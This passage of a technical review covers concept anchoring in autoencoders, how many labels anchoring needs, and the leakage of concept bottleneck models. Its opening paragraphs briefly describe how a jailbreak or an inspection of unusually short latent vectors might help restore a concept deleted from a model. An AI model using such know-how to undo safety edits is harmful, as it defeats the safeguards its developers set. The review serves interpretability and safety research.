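Pruning deletes the coordinate from the network instead of setting its weights to zero, as ablation does. In the five-coordinate model, the two methods gave identical errors for all 17 colours. Pruning hides that a coordinate is missing, though Fraser and Wielopolski expect that the removed concept may still leave a detectable imprint on the others.

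Ablation can leave a more obvious trace. In the earlier example, the encoder's output for red had a length of about 3 before ablation and 0.05 afterwards. Anyone who can inspect the vectors before the normalization step could look for unusually short ones and learn which inputs depended on the missing coordinate. Fraser and Wielopolski say this could help an attacker restore the concept, but leave open whether it would work in practice.

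*Experiment 2.6* gives two reasons for deleting a concept from a model's weights. Users of a closed model should be unable to bring the concept back with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards. With an open-weight model, it should be harder to teach the concept again by further training. The colour experiments do not test the second claim, because they measure the error with the original decoder and do not retrain the network after ablation. The four remaining coordinates may still distinguish reds from other colours. If so, a retrained decoder could learn to reproduce red without any change to the encoder.

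## How many labels are needed and how accurate they must be

In the colour experiments, about 83 "red" labels per run were enough to align red with its target axis. Many arrangements of the latent space allow equally good reconstruction, so the labels only had to select one in which red lies along that axis.

### Narrowing down the possibilities

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives a small example of how quickly labels can narrow a choice. Suppose a network has sorted images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 into four groups, but nothing yet determines which group is which digit. The training data require only that the digits of the first and fourth groups add up to 3, and that those of the second and third do too. Eight assignments of digits to groups satisfy both conditions.

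If someone now labels an image from the second group as a 1, the third group must be 2 and the first group is either 0 or 3, which a second label can settle. (Listing the assignments left after the first label gives two, not the four that Takemura and colleagues report.) A label with r possible values can at best divide the number of remaining assignments by r, so choosing among N assignments takes at least log N / log r labels. For eight assignments and four digits that is 1.5, so at least two labels are needed. In the worst case, someone may have to label every group whose digit is still in doubt.

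A latent space has infinitely many rotations, so we instead count the angles needed to specify one. In d dimensions, placing the first axis takes d − 1 angles, placing the second at right angles to it takes d − 2, and so on, for a total of d(d − 1)/2. Fixing one concept's direction determines the first d − 1 angles and leaves (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 undetermined.

| Dimensions | Angles in a rotation | Fixed by one direction | Left free |
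|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 512 | 130,816 | 511 | 130,305 |

A single labelled example has a latent vector of d numbers, which is enough to determine the d − 1 angles of a direction. If every example of red had the same latent vector, one correct label would therefore be enough. Designers need more than one because examples of a concept differ and some labels are wrong.

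This count assumes that unlabelled training has grouped the concept's examples together, leaving only a rotation to choose. This may not hold, because unlabelled data alone isn't enough to distinguish the true concepts from mixtures of them. According to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025), comparing two classes can separate the concepts that only one of them has, but not those that both share, such as "furry" when both classes are furry animals. For a shared concept, training on labels would have to change how the examples are arranged in the representation as well as rotate it.

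### How accurately examples determine a direction

Suppose the latent vectors of a concept's examples have mean μ and vary around it independently, with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The average of n labelled examples then differs from μ by about σ/√n in each coordinate, or σ√(d/n) in total length. In a space with many dimensions, almost all of that difference is at right angles to μ, so the average points away from μ by an angle of about

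arctan(σ√(d/n) / ‖μ‖).

With σ = 0.1 and ‖μ‖ = 1, this gives the following errors.

| Labelled examples | 4 dimensions | 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11° | 66° |
| 10 | 4° | 36° |
| 100 | 1° | 13° |
| 1,000 | 0.4° | 4° |

An error of 13 degrees is small for many purposes, but suppressing the estimated direction would leave 22 per cent of the concept's mean vector in place. The number of examples has to grow in proportion to the dimension d to keep the angle constant.

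*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) derives a related lower bound for networks that learn a target from labelled examples. The number of examples must grow with the negative logarithm of the probability that a network with random weights already matches the target. The probability that a random direction falls within a given angle of a target direction shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions, d, so the bound suggests that learning a single direction also requires a number of examples roughly proportional to d.

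The arctan formula describes a direction that a researcher estimates in a finished network. With anchoring, the target itself has no error because the designer chose it, but the labels still determine what ends up there. Over n labelled samples, the anchor terms add up to

Σ (1 − ẑᵢ · v) = n(1 − z̄ · v),

where z̄ is the average of the labelled latent vectors. If training turns the whole arrangement without otherwise changing it, this sum is lowest when z̄ points along v. The concept's true mean then misses the target by the angle between it and z̄, which is the angle in the table. In practice, the anchor term also changes the encoder and pulls the labelled examples together, so σ shrinks during training and the formula is only a guide.

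It also assumes that the examples vary independently. If all the examples labelled red are photographs of sports cars, their average includes whatever sports cars have in common, and labelling more sports cars does not remove it.

### Finding the right coordinate takes fewer labels

The problem is easier if unlabelled training has already given each concept its own coordinate and the only unknown is which coordinate belongs to which concept. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) proves how many labels are enough in this case. It starts from causal representation learning, a family of methods that recover the variables behind the data. These methods avoid the impossibility theorem for unlabelled data by using extra information, such as the order of events in time.

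For each concept, Fokkema and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the label from all d coordinates, with a penalty that pushes the coefficients of irrelevant coordinates to zero. They then choose the one-to-one matching of concepts to coordinates that has the largest coefficients in total. A sufficient number of labelled examples is

n ≥ 64c²σ²(p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E².

Here σ is the noise in the labels, and p is the number of features computed from each coordinate (one if the relationship is a straight line). The probability of a wrong match is at most δ, and c is a constant that increases with the correlation between coordinates. E is the permitted error in the coefficients, which must be at most half the size of the true coefficient for the matching to be right.

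The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of dimensions, which appears in the formula only inside a logarithm. With p = 1, σ = 0.1, a true coefficient of 1, a 5 per cent chance of failure and correlations of at most 1/28, the formula gives about 2,500 labels for 10 coordinates and about 4,500 for 1,000. Estimating an arbitrary direction to a fixed accuracy would take 100 times as many labels in 1,000 dimensions as in 10, because it means setting 999 angles rather than picking one coordinate from a list.

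Fokkema and colleagues needed far fewer labels in their experiments than the bound requires. The table gives the share of concepts that their linear estimator matched to the wrong coordinate, for representations from three existing methods.

| Representation and data | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE, simulated time series | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| iVAE, simulated time series | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% |
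| CITRIS-VAE, rendered images | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% |
| iVAE, rendered images | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows use the same data and the same labels, so the difference comes from the unlabelled training. DMS-VAE had largely separated the ten variables, and 20 labels were enough to identify which coordinate matched each one. iVAE had not, and a fifth of its matches were still wrong with 100 labels. Extra labels helped identify the best available coordinate for each variable but didn't improve the coordinate itself. With 10,000 labels every match was right, but predictions from the iVAE coordinates explained only 28 per cent of the variation in the variables, compared with 77 per cent for DMS-VAE.

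Unlike this procedure, Sparse Concept Anchoring uses its labels during training, when the arrangement of the representation can still change. This may help when training without labels would leave a concept scattered, but the guarantee doesn't cover labels used during training, and no comparable theorem exists for the anchor term.

### One hundred labels or a thousand

In the largest experiment on this question, *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 52,000 variational autoencoders. They used four collections of small images for which the factors that vary, such as position, size or angle, are known exactly for every image. For each collection, they assumed they had labels for either 100 or 1,000 images. One hundred labels cover 0.01 per cent of the largest collection and 0.5 per cent of the smallest.

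They compared two uses for the labels. The first is model selection, in which a researcher trains 36 models without labels and then uses the labelled images to pick the one whose coordinates best separate the factors. This requires no change to training. 100 labels were usually enough to recognize the good models, and using 1,000 did not improve the selected models.

The second use adds the labels to the loss. Locatello and colleagues assigned one coordinate to each factor in advance, rescaled the factor's values a to lie between 0 and 1, and added

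−Σ [a log s(z) + (1 − a) log(1 − s(z))],

where z is the value on the assigned coordinate and s is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is lowest when s(z) = a. A plain squared error between s(z) and a gave significantly worse results. Of every 100 labels, 90 went into this loss and 10 served to choose among the finished models.

With 100 exact labels, a model trained with labels in the loss scored best in 70.5 per cent of trials, each using a randomly chosen data set and disentanglement score. An encoder trained only on the labelled images, with no reconstruction task, did worse than the models that also used unlabelled images. This supports the idea that the representation gets most of its structure from the unlabelled data.

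Locatello and colleagues then made the labels worse in three ways. Binned labels took at most five values, as if an annotator had sorted objects into rough size classes. In noisy labels, each value had a 10 per cent chance of being random. Partial labels covered only two factors, chosen at random. The table shows, for each of four kinds of autoencoder, how often putting the labels in the loss beat using them to select models by a score called the mutual information gap. The standard error of each percentage is between 3 and 5 points.

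| Labels | 100 labelled images | 1,000 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 53.9–64.9% | 74.2–75.2% |
| Binned | 50.4–60.5% | 63.2–75.2% |
| Noisy | 49.6–63.3% | 63.7–72.9% |
| Partial | 34.1–48.4% | 47.2–68.8% |

These percentages compare two uses of the same labels, so they don't measure how much the imprecision itself hurt performance. Locatello and colleagues found that none of the three kinds of imprecision made the models significantly worse. Rough labels sometimes helped, probably because they reduced overfitting. The researchers recommend labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors accurately.

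Partial labels, which cover only some of the factors, come closest to the case of anchoring a single concept, and they are the only kind for which using 100 labels in the loss gave no advantage. However, the disentanglement scores measure how well a model separates all the factors, including those without labels. A designer who cares only about red needs a different measure, and Locatello and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to adapt the existing scores. Their results show that a hundred labels can influence a representation, but not how many are needed to anchor one concept.

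Nie, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *An Improved Semi-Supervised VAE for Learning Disentangled Representations*, used exact labels in the decoder as well. Whenever a label was available, the decoder also had to produce the image from the true factor values in place of the encoder's estimates. This beat the earlier loss in most comparisons, and the results varied less between runs as the number of labels increased. But they labelled between 1 and 2.5 per cent of collections with up to 737,280 images, which means at least 4,800 labelled images, and that can still be a lot of work for annotators.

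### What "under 0.1 per cent" counts

Fraser and Wielopolski state that their method needs labels for less than 0.1 per cent of training examples per concept. To see what that means, it helps to follow how a colour got its label. Each time a colour (r, g, b) appeared in a batch, a random draw labelled it "red" with probability

0.08 [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸.

The training colours came from a grid of 512, with eight evenly spaced levels each of red, green and blue. A run drew 96,064 samples from this grid, so each colour appeared about 188 times. A label event is one occurrence of a labelled sample, so the same colour can produce several.

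| Colour | Chance of a label each time | Expected label events per run |
|---|---|---|
| Pure red (1, 0, 0) | 8% | 15 |
| One step toward orange (1, 0.14, 0) | 4.4% | 8.3 |
| Two steps toward orange (1, 0.29, 0) | 2.3% | 4.4 |
| Slightly darker red (0.86, 0, 0) | 2.3% | 4.4 |
| Nearly orange (1, 0.43, 0) | 1.2% | 2.2 |
| Yellow (1, 1, 0) | 0.03% | 0.06 |
| Cyan (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Adding up all 512 colours gives about 86 expected label events, or 0.09 per cent of the samples. Fraser and Wielopolski report 83 ± 8, which agrees with this and with the spread of about 9 that chance alone would produce. (Drawing colours from the continuous cube would have given only about 38.)

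The figure of 0.1 per cent is therefore the share of all examples the network saw, counting repeats, that carried a label. The seven reddest colours account for more than half of those labels. About 30 of the 512 colours in the grid would receive a label at least once, so a person who went through the grid once and marked the same colours would have labelled about 6 per cent of the data.

The claim also fits red better than Fraser and Wielopolski's other concept, "vibrant", whose label occurred 108 ± 11 times per run, or about 0.11 per cent.

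The method also needs few label events, meaning the times training uses a labelled example. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, every one of a million updates included a batch of labelled images, so each labelled image influenced training many times. In the colour autoencoder, 83 labelled samples in the whole run were enough. The colours are an easy case, though, because the latent space has only four dimensions and every red has close neighbours that move with it when the encoder changes. If training passed through a data set only once, every label event would need its own labelled example.

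Red might need fewer than 83 events, since all 60 runs of each main experiment produced the intended arrangement. Fraser and Wielopolski did not test this in their published experiments with red, which all used the same labelling formula with the same rate and sharpness. They expect the required share to be larger for concepts whose examples occupy a higher-dimensional or more strongly curved region of the latent space, as examples of concepts in language probably do.

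### Random errors and systematic errors

The colour labels were noisy. Pure red went unlabelled 92 per cent of the time, and most labels went to other colours. Neither kind of noise did much harm, and the formula for the summed anchor loss explains why.

A missing label costs little because the anchor term does not treat an unlabelled red as an example of "not red", as an ordinary classifier would. Missing labels therefore only reduce n. (The repulsion terms do push unlabelled reds away from the axis.)

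Wrong labels affect the result only by changing the average z̄. If 10 per cent of the labels fall on random inputs whose latent vectors point in all directions and cancel out, the average becomes 0.9μ, which is shorter than μ but points the same way. In the 512-dimensional example with 100 labels, the expected error rises from 13 to about 14 degrees, and adding more labels reduces it again.

Now suppose that the wrong 10 per cent all come from one other concept, with a mean vector ν of the same length as μ and at right angles to it. The average is 0.9μ + 0.1ν, which points 6 degrees away from μ. With 100 labels, the random error of 13 degrees would hide this. Collecting 10,000 labels of the same kind reduces the random error to about 1 degree, but the 6-degree error remains, so the direction represents a slightly different concept.

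The colour labels had almost no error of this second kind. The labelling formula treats green and blue alike, so for every orange labelled "red" there was, on average, a pink labelled "red" too. The average labelled colour is about (0.95, 0.13, 0.13), which is slightly washed out but has the same hue as pure red. If an annotator had instead moved each pinkish colour's label to the orange with its green and blue values swapped, the number of labels would be the same, but the average would be (0.95, 0.22, 0.04), about 12 degrees toward orange on the colour wheel.

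The colour labels were also an easier test than ordinary labelling errors because each appearance of a colour had its own random draw. An orange labelled "red" in one batch was usually unlabelled in the next, whereas a mislabelled image in an ordinary data set keeps its wrong label throughout training. If only a few images have labels, these fixed mistakes may not cancel out. Locatello and colleagues' noisy labels are a better test because the errors were part of a fixed set of 100 or 1,000 labelled images. The models still did well when each value had a 10 per cent chance of being random.

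Their study also tests a consistent labelling error. For each factor, they shuffled the numbers that stand for its values, so that sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 might become 3, 1, 4 and 2. Objects of the same size still shared a label, and the test scores ignore the order of the values, so the labels lost none of the information that the scores measure. But the loss now pushed each coordinate to follow the shuffled order, and putting labels in the loss no longer gave an advantage. With 100 labelled images, models trained on the shuffled labels beat models selected with correct labels in only 30.5 to 39.5 per cent of trials, depending on the kind of autoencoder. With 1,000, they did so in 42.3 to 48.0 per cent.

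This comparison of random and consistent errors is uneven, because shuffling can change nearly every label while the noise affected about a tenth of them. Shuffling also has no equivalent for a concept that is either present or absent. Still, the shuffling result shows that labels can harm a network even when they are perfectly consistent with one another, so agreement between annotators isn't enough to show that labels are good.

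For language models, Fraser and Wielopolski suggest labelling passages by their source or with an automatic labeller, and hope that the method's robustness to label noise will make these labels good enough. But the errors in such labels are unlikely to be random. If every passage labelled "biology" comes from a textbook, the label also marks textbook prose, and the anchor would pull both biology and textbook prose toward the same direction. Adding a few biology passages from other kinds of writing would do more to correct this than adding thousands more from textbooks.

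## Comparison with concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from its input, then computes its output from those predictions alone. As in Sparse Concept Anchoring, the designer decides before training where each named concept is represented. But a bottleneck model assigns every unit in one layer to a named concept, so all the concepts need labels and the layer has no units for unnamed concepts.

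*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) turns ordinary image classifiers into bottlenecks by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that compares each unit with its concept's label. A concept predictor g maps the input x to concept scores, and a label predictor f maps those scores to an answer, so the output is f(g(x)).

### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose a small concept bottleneck model must classify a photograph of a bird as an American goldfinch or a yellow warbler. Both species have yellow bellies, but a male goldfinch also has black wings and a cone-shaped beak. For each species, f computes a weighted sum of the concepts' predicted probabilities. The photograph shows a goldfinch with its wings in shadow.

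| Concept | Predicted probability | Weight for goldfinch | Weight for warbler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| Cone-shaped beak | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Yellow belly | 0.9 | 1 | 3 |

The goldfinch scores 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.0 and the warbler scores 2.7. The softmax function converts these scores into a 67 per cent probability for the warbler. A birdwatcher can see from the table that the mistake comes from the wings, and change the wing value from 0.2 to 1. This raises the goldfinch's score to 4.4 and its probability to 85 per cent.

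Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the true labels. One of their models graded the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. Correcting two concepts reduced its root mean square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also improved bird classification, although a large gain required correcting several groups of related concepts.

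### Training schemes and accuracy on birds

Koh and colleagues trained f and g in three ways. In independent training, g learns to predict concepts from images while f learns to predict the species from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns in the same way first, and f then learns to predict the species from g's predictions. In joint training, f and g learn together by minimizing the species loss plus λ times the concept loss.

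The table shows their results on Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), 11,788 photographs of 200 species that are the standard test for these models.

| Model | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint bottleneck | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | – |
| Ordinary network with an added concept loss | 83.8% | – |

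Joint training gave the most accurate bottleneck, but corrections worked best after independent training. This makes sense because a correction replaces a predicted concept value with the true one, and only the independently trained label predictor f learned from true values.

The labels took far more work than those for the colour autoencoder. Crowdworkers answered 312 yes-or-no questions about every photograph, or nearly 3.7 million in total. Each answer came from one person who was not a bird expert. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", all of them received it. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had.

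The result is a table of 200 species by 112 concepts, or 22,400 entries. Someone could in principle fill it in from a field guide without looking at the photographs. That would take much less work, but the entries describe what a species usually looks like, and a particular photograph may not show the bird's legs or tail.

Concept labels can also reduce the amount of training data needed. On the X-ray data, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the examples matched the ordinary network trained on all of them. There was no such reduction on the bird data.

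### Explaining all of a decision or part of it

A bottleneck can only be accurate if its concepts capture everything in the input that matters for the output. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure this with a completeness score,

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. The numerator is the information that the concepts c provide about the label y, and the denominator is the information that c and the input x together provide about y. A score of 1 means that the concepts are sufficient.

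Identifying one of 200 equally common bird species takes log₂ 200, about 7.6 bits. A yes-or-no concept provides at most 1 bit, so a classifier needs at least eight concepts, and each accounts for at most 13 per cent of the information. A concept that only ten species have provides 0.29 bits, or about 4 per cent. If a designer anchored one concept in a bird classifier, the concept's direction would explain a similarly small share, assuming the direction carried only that concept.

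Anchoring does not need a complete list of concepts because the rest of the latent vector can encode everything else. This makes it suitable for tasks such as reconstructing colours, where it would be hard to list enough concepts to determine the output. The drawback is that the network's decision can depend on features nobody has named.

Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one kind of scenery for training, then shuffled the sceneries for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds, while the joint and independent bottlenecks each misidentified 48.2 per cent. A concept such as "black wings" occurs in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it. A network with a few anchored concepts could still use the background through its free coordinates.

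The ordinary network with an added concept loss also has labels for the concepts and freedom to represent other things. It was the most accurate model in the table, so training for concepts need not reduce accuracy on the task. However, changing one of its concept predictions does not change the species it outputs, because that output does not depend on the prediction. In the colour autoencoder, the decoder takes the anchored coordinate directly as input, so changing the coordinate does change the output.

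Koh and colleagues also consider adding a direct path from the input to the output of a bottleneck model, to make up for missing concepts. They warn that this path might also use information about a named concept. Changing that concept's score would then not change everything that depends on the concept. The free coordinates of an anchored network create the same risk.

### Cheaper labels and what they give up

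Several kinds of bottleneck reduce the number of labels that people have to supply.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses a language model to list concepts for each class. It then connects the concepts to images with a vision-language model, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. This approach is still in use. *SketchXplain* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o to generate concepts for dog breeds, land animals and vehicles, because those image collections had no concept labels.

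Label-free concept bottleneck models don't require anyone to label concepts in images, so no human labels confirm that a score reflects its concept. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which label-free concept scores kept 87 to 90 per cent of their value after the relevant part of the image was removed. The lists of concepts can also be too long to inspect. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) reports that 4,238 concepts in a label-free bottleneck influenced the classification of an average image from ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

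A semi-supervised concept bottleneck model learns from both labelled and unlabelled images. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes one for medical images and reports tests with 10 or 40 per cent of the concept labels available. The method infers labels for unlabelled images from the similarity between image features and concept representations. This reduces the labelling work, but the model also trains on any systematic mistakes in the inferred labels.

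Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026), in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning*, use a method closer to anchoring. Their network finds the objects in a scene, reconstructs the image, and reserves a block of coordinates for each category of concept, such as shape or colour. One loss term trains each block with the available labels, and another discourages correlation between blocks. During training, the method moves coordinates from categories the network has learned well to those it has learned less well.

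Tiwari and colleagues labelled between 1 and 15 per cent of the training images, or 700 to about 10,000 of the 70,000 rendered scenes in one collection. They report higher concept accuracy than other bottleneck models achieved with equally few labels. But they still needed labels for every category, because a separate logic program has to solve the task using only the predicted concepts.

Schrodi and colleagues extract concepts from an ordinary trained classifier. They collect its latent vectors as the rows of a matrix A, then look for non-negative matrices U and C that minimize ‖A − UC‖². Each row of C is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts needed to approximate one image's latent vector. A filter keeps only the image's highest cosine similarities to the concept vectors, and a linear classifier takes these as input. On ImageNet, the filter left an average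 of 42 of the 3,000 concepts active per image.

*AnyBottle* (2026) builds a bottleneck from a ready-made pool of discovered concepts. It adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that best explains the remaining differences between the bottleneck and an unrestricted classifier. The finished model can stop after a few concepts on an easy input and use more on a hard one. In tests on six image and two text data sets, its bottlenecks needed fewer concepts than those of other annotation-free methods.

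Concept discovery requires no concept labels, but the designer does not choose the concepts, and someone must then interpret them. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) makes this point about unsupervised methods in general. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a procedure that adds some supervision by naming the discovered concepts, labelling each as present or absent in a subset of the images, and training a sequential bottleneck on those labels.

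Havasi and colleagues add a few unlabeled yes-or-no concepts alongside the named ones, and training determines what they represent. The designer can then name fewer concepts without losing as much accuracy. Users who need an explanation entirely in terms of named concepts can average over the unnamed ones, but this discards the information the unnamed concepts carry about the particular input. Concept embedding models go further and give every named concept a vector as well as a score. In both approaches, part of the decision has no explanation in words.

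### How concept scores leak

Concept scores can leak information, as the axes in concept whitening do. Havasi and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has to distinguish cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so the concepts should be useless.

Suppose the concept predictor outputs 0.91 for fur and 0.89 for tail when the image shows a cat, and the reverse for a dog. Compared with outputting 0.90 for both concepts in every image, this raises the concept loss by only about 0.0001. But if the label predictor multiplies the difference between the two outputs by 300, it can identify the animal with over 99 per cent confidence, and the task loss falls from 0.69 to less than 0.01. Joint training therefore favours hiding the animal's identity in small differences between concept outputs, especially when the concept loss has a low weight.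 Koh and colleagues used a weight of λ = 0.01 for the birds.

Correcting a score can now make the prediction worse. If someone confirms that a dog has fur and raises its fur score from 0.89 to 1, that score exceeds the tail score and the model predicts "cat".

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on the knee X-rays by training bottlenecks with a single concept. The table gives the range of root mean square errors over the ten concepts. For comparison, the last row shows the error when the label predictor receives the true concept values.

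| Training | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a model with one concept predicted nearly as well as a model with ten, and much better than the concept's true value would allow, so the concept's score must have carried other information about the X-ray. Independent training gave errors close to those from predicting with the true concept values. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that it may be the only training scheme that meets the original aims of a bottleneck.

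Sequential training can also produce concept predictions that carry extra information about the task, even though the concept predictor never receives the task labels. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to recognize the digits 4 and 5 on a set of images that contained neither. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. Because both concepts were absent from every image, the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

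The predicted probability that an image is a "4" depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 may lie closer to that boundary than a 0 does, even though neither is a 4. The label predictor can use these small differences in probability to recover something about the digit's shape.

### Thresholds, spare units and leakage scores

Thresholding removes the small differences by turning every score into 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor. In the example above, cats and dogs then both have the scores (1, 1). Experiments in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used data in which the concepts carried no information about the label. The label predictor still reached high accuracy with graded scores, but its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent with thresholded scores, as it should.

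Missing concepts also hurt accuracy more with thresholding, because the scores can no longer make up for them. Havasi and colleagues compensate by using their unnamed units and by predicting each concept from both the image and the concepts already predicted. The network can then learn, for example, that an animal with fur is unlikely to have scales. They report that these changes make thresholded bottlenecks competitive in accuracy with ones that leak.

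Unnamed units don't stop leakage when the named scores remain graded. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the task was to predict whether at least two were true. They named only two of the concepts and trained the bottleneck jointly. Knowing the true values of those two allows an AUC of at most 0.875, because the third concept decides the answer whenever the two differ. The bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third concept.

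When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled unit for the missing concept, the unit did not consistently learn that concept and sometimes picked up information about the named ones. Anchoring may have the same problem, because it also leaves some coordinates free for the unnamed content.

Leakage is difficult to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. In one example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The paper measures leakage by how much better a classifier predicts the label from the predicted concepts than from their true values. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines a similar quantity, I(y; ĉ | c), which is the information that the predicted scores ĉ provide about the label y once the true concepts c are known.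 *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz et al., 2025) found that such estimates depend on the classifier used to make them.

A low leakage score doesn't always mean that a model's concepts explain its decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, including an energy-based bottleneck with a leakage score close to zero. The score was low because the model predicted the label from the image instead of from the concepts, so its concept scores explained nothing about the decision.

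### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

To test how much of the accuracy on CUB the concepts can account for, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the species from the crowdworkers' original answers for each photograph. The best classifier was right 37.5 per cent of the time, whereas published bottlenecks often exceed 70 per cent. The answers are noisy and leave out fine differences, so this figure is only a rough guide to the accuracy a bottleneck could reach from the concepts alone.

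The species-wide labels partly explain the gap. They agree with the answers for individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time, partly because they mark parts that a photograph doesn't show. A concept predictor with 95 per cent accuracy on these labels must therefore be inferring some concepts from the species. In principle, it could recognize the species and then output that species' labels.

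Thresholding cannot prevent this, because a row of 112 zeros and ones can identify a species by itself. Saralajew and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the scores of a joint bottleneck trained on species-wide labels. The classifier identified 69.0 per cent of the birds from the graded scores and 68.5 per cent from the thresholded ones.

They then limited the part of the image that each score could depend on. The table shows how well a linear classifier identified the species from the resulting scores.

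| Area available for each score | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts and species jointly | 70.6% | 55.0% |

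The scores lost most of their species information when they no longer depended on the whole bird and its surroundings. Joint training restored some of it but made the concepts less accurate. Changing the area also meant changing the type of network, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of area.

Even small patches did not guarantee that a score depended on the right part of the bird. With species-wide labels, the highest-scoring patch was close to the right part 80 per cent of the time for head concepts, but only 18 per cent for body concepts. The head is a good clue to the species, so the network used it to infer the colour of the wings and tail. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59 per cent for head concepts and 46 per cent for body concepts, so the species-wide labels had caused much of the problem. Similarly, labelling textbook passages "biology" would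 pull textbook prose toward the anchor for biology.

### Whether anchored directions leak

The colour autoencoder has both features that encourage leakage in bottlenecks. Its anchored coordinate is a graded number, and the task loss and the anchor term train it together. Leakage occurred in the four-coordinate model, where red's axis also carried information about cyan.

The cause resembles the missing third concept in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment, because four coordinates left no spare capacity for reconstruction. Their result suggests that spare capacity alone is not enough, but their models had no repulsion terms. The five-coordinate autoencoder had both spare capacity and repulsion terms, and removing red from it left cyan intact.

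Thresholding would be a poor remedy here because orange needs an intermediate value on red's axis, and rounding that value to 0 or 1 would make the decoder confuse orange with another colour. An anchored coordinate therefore relies on some overlap between related concepts.

Leakage also has different consequences in the two methods. In a bottleneck, it makes the explanation misleading and can cause a correct edit to produce a wrong answer. With an anchored coordinate, which isn't meant to explain the whole output, removing the concept also damages any other content that shares the coordinate.

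Information about a concept can also bypass its named score. The structure of an ordinary bottleneck prevents this, but a concept embedding model allows it because it has vectors alongside the scores. Saralajew and colleagues trained such a model on labels for individual photographs. It identified 67.5 per cent of the birds, but a linear classifier using only its concept scores identified 52.2 per cent. In a version trained on species-wide labels, blurring the body part that a concept refers to lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases.

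An anchored network with many free coordinates could behave in the same way. In the colour autoencoder, normalization prevents this for a red that lies exactly on its target. It cannot prevent it in a wide layer that represents many properties of an input at once, because the input's latent vector must have components in many directions besides the anchor.

### Labels, explanation and scale

The last column lists the largest system in the experiments described so far. For concept whitening, it excludes the later adaptation to already trained language models.

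| Method | Concept labels from people | What the named concepts explain | Change to the network | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bottleneck | All concepts for all training images | The whole decision, apart from leakage | One layer becomes a list of concepts | Inception-v3, 200 bird species |
| Label-free bottleneck | None | The whole decision, but through thousands of concepts | Concept layer added to a trained network | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
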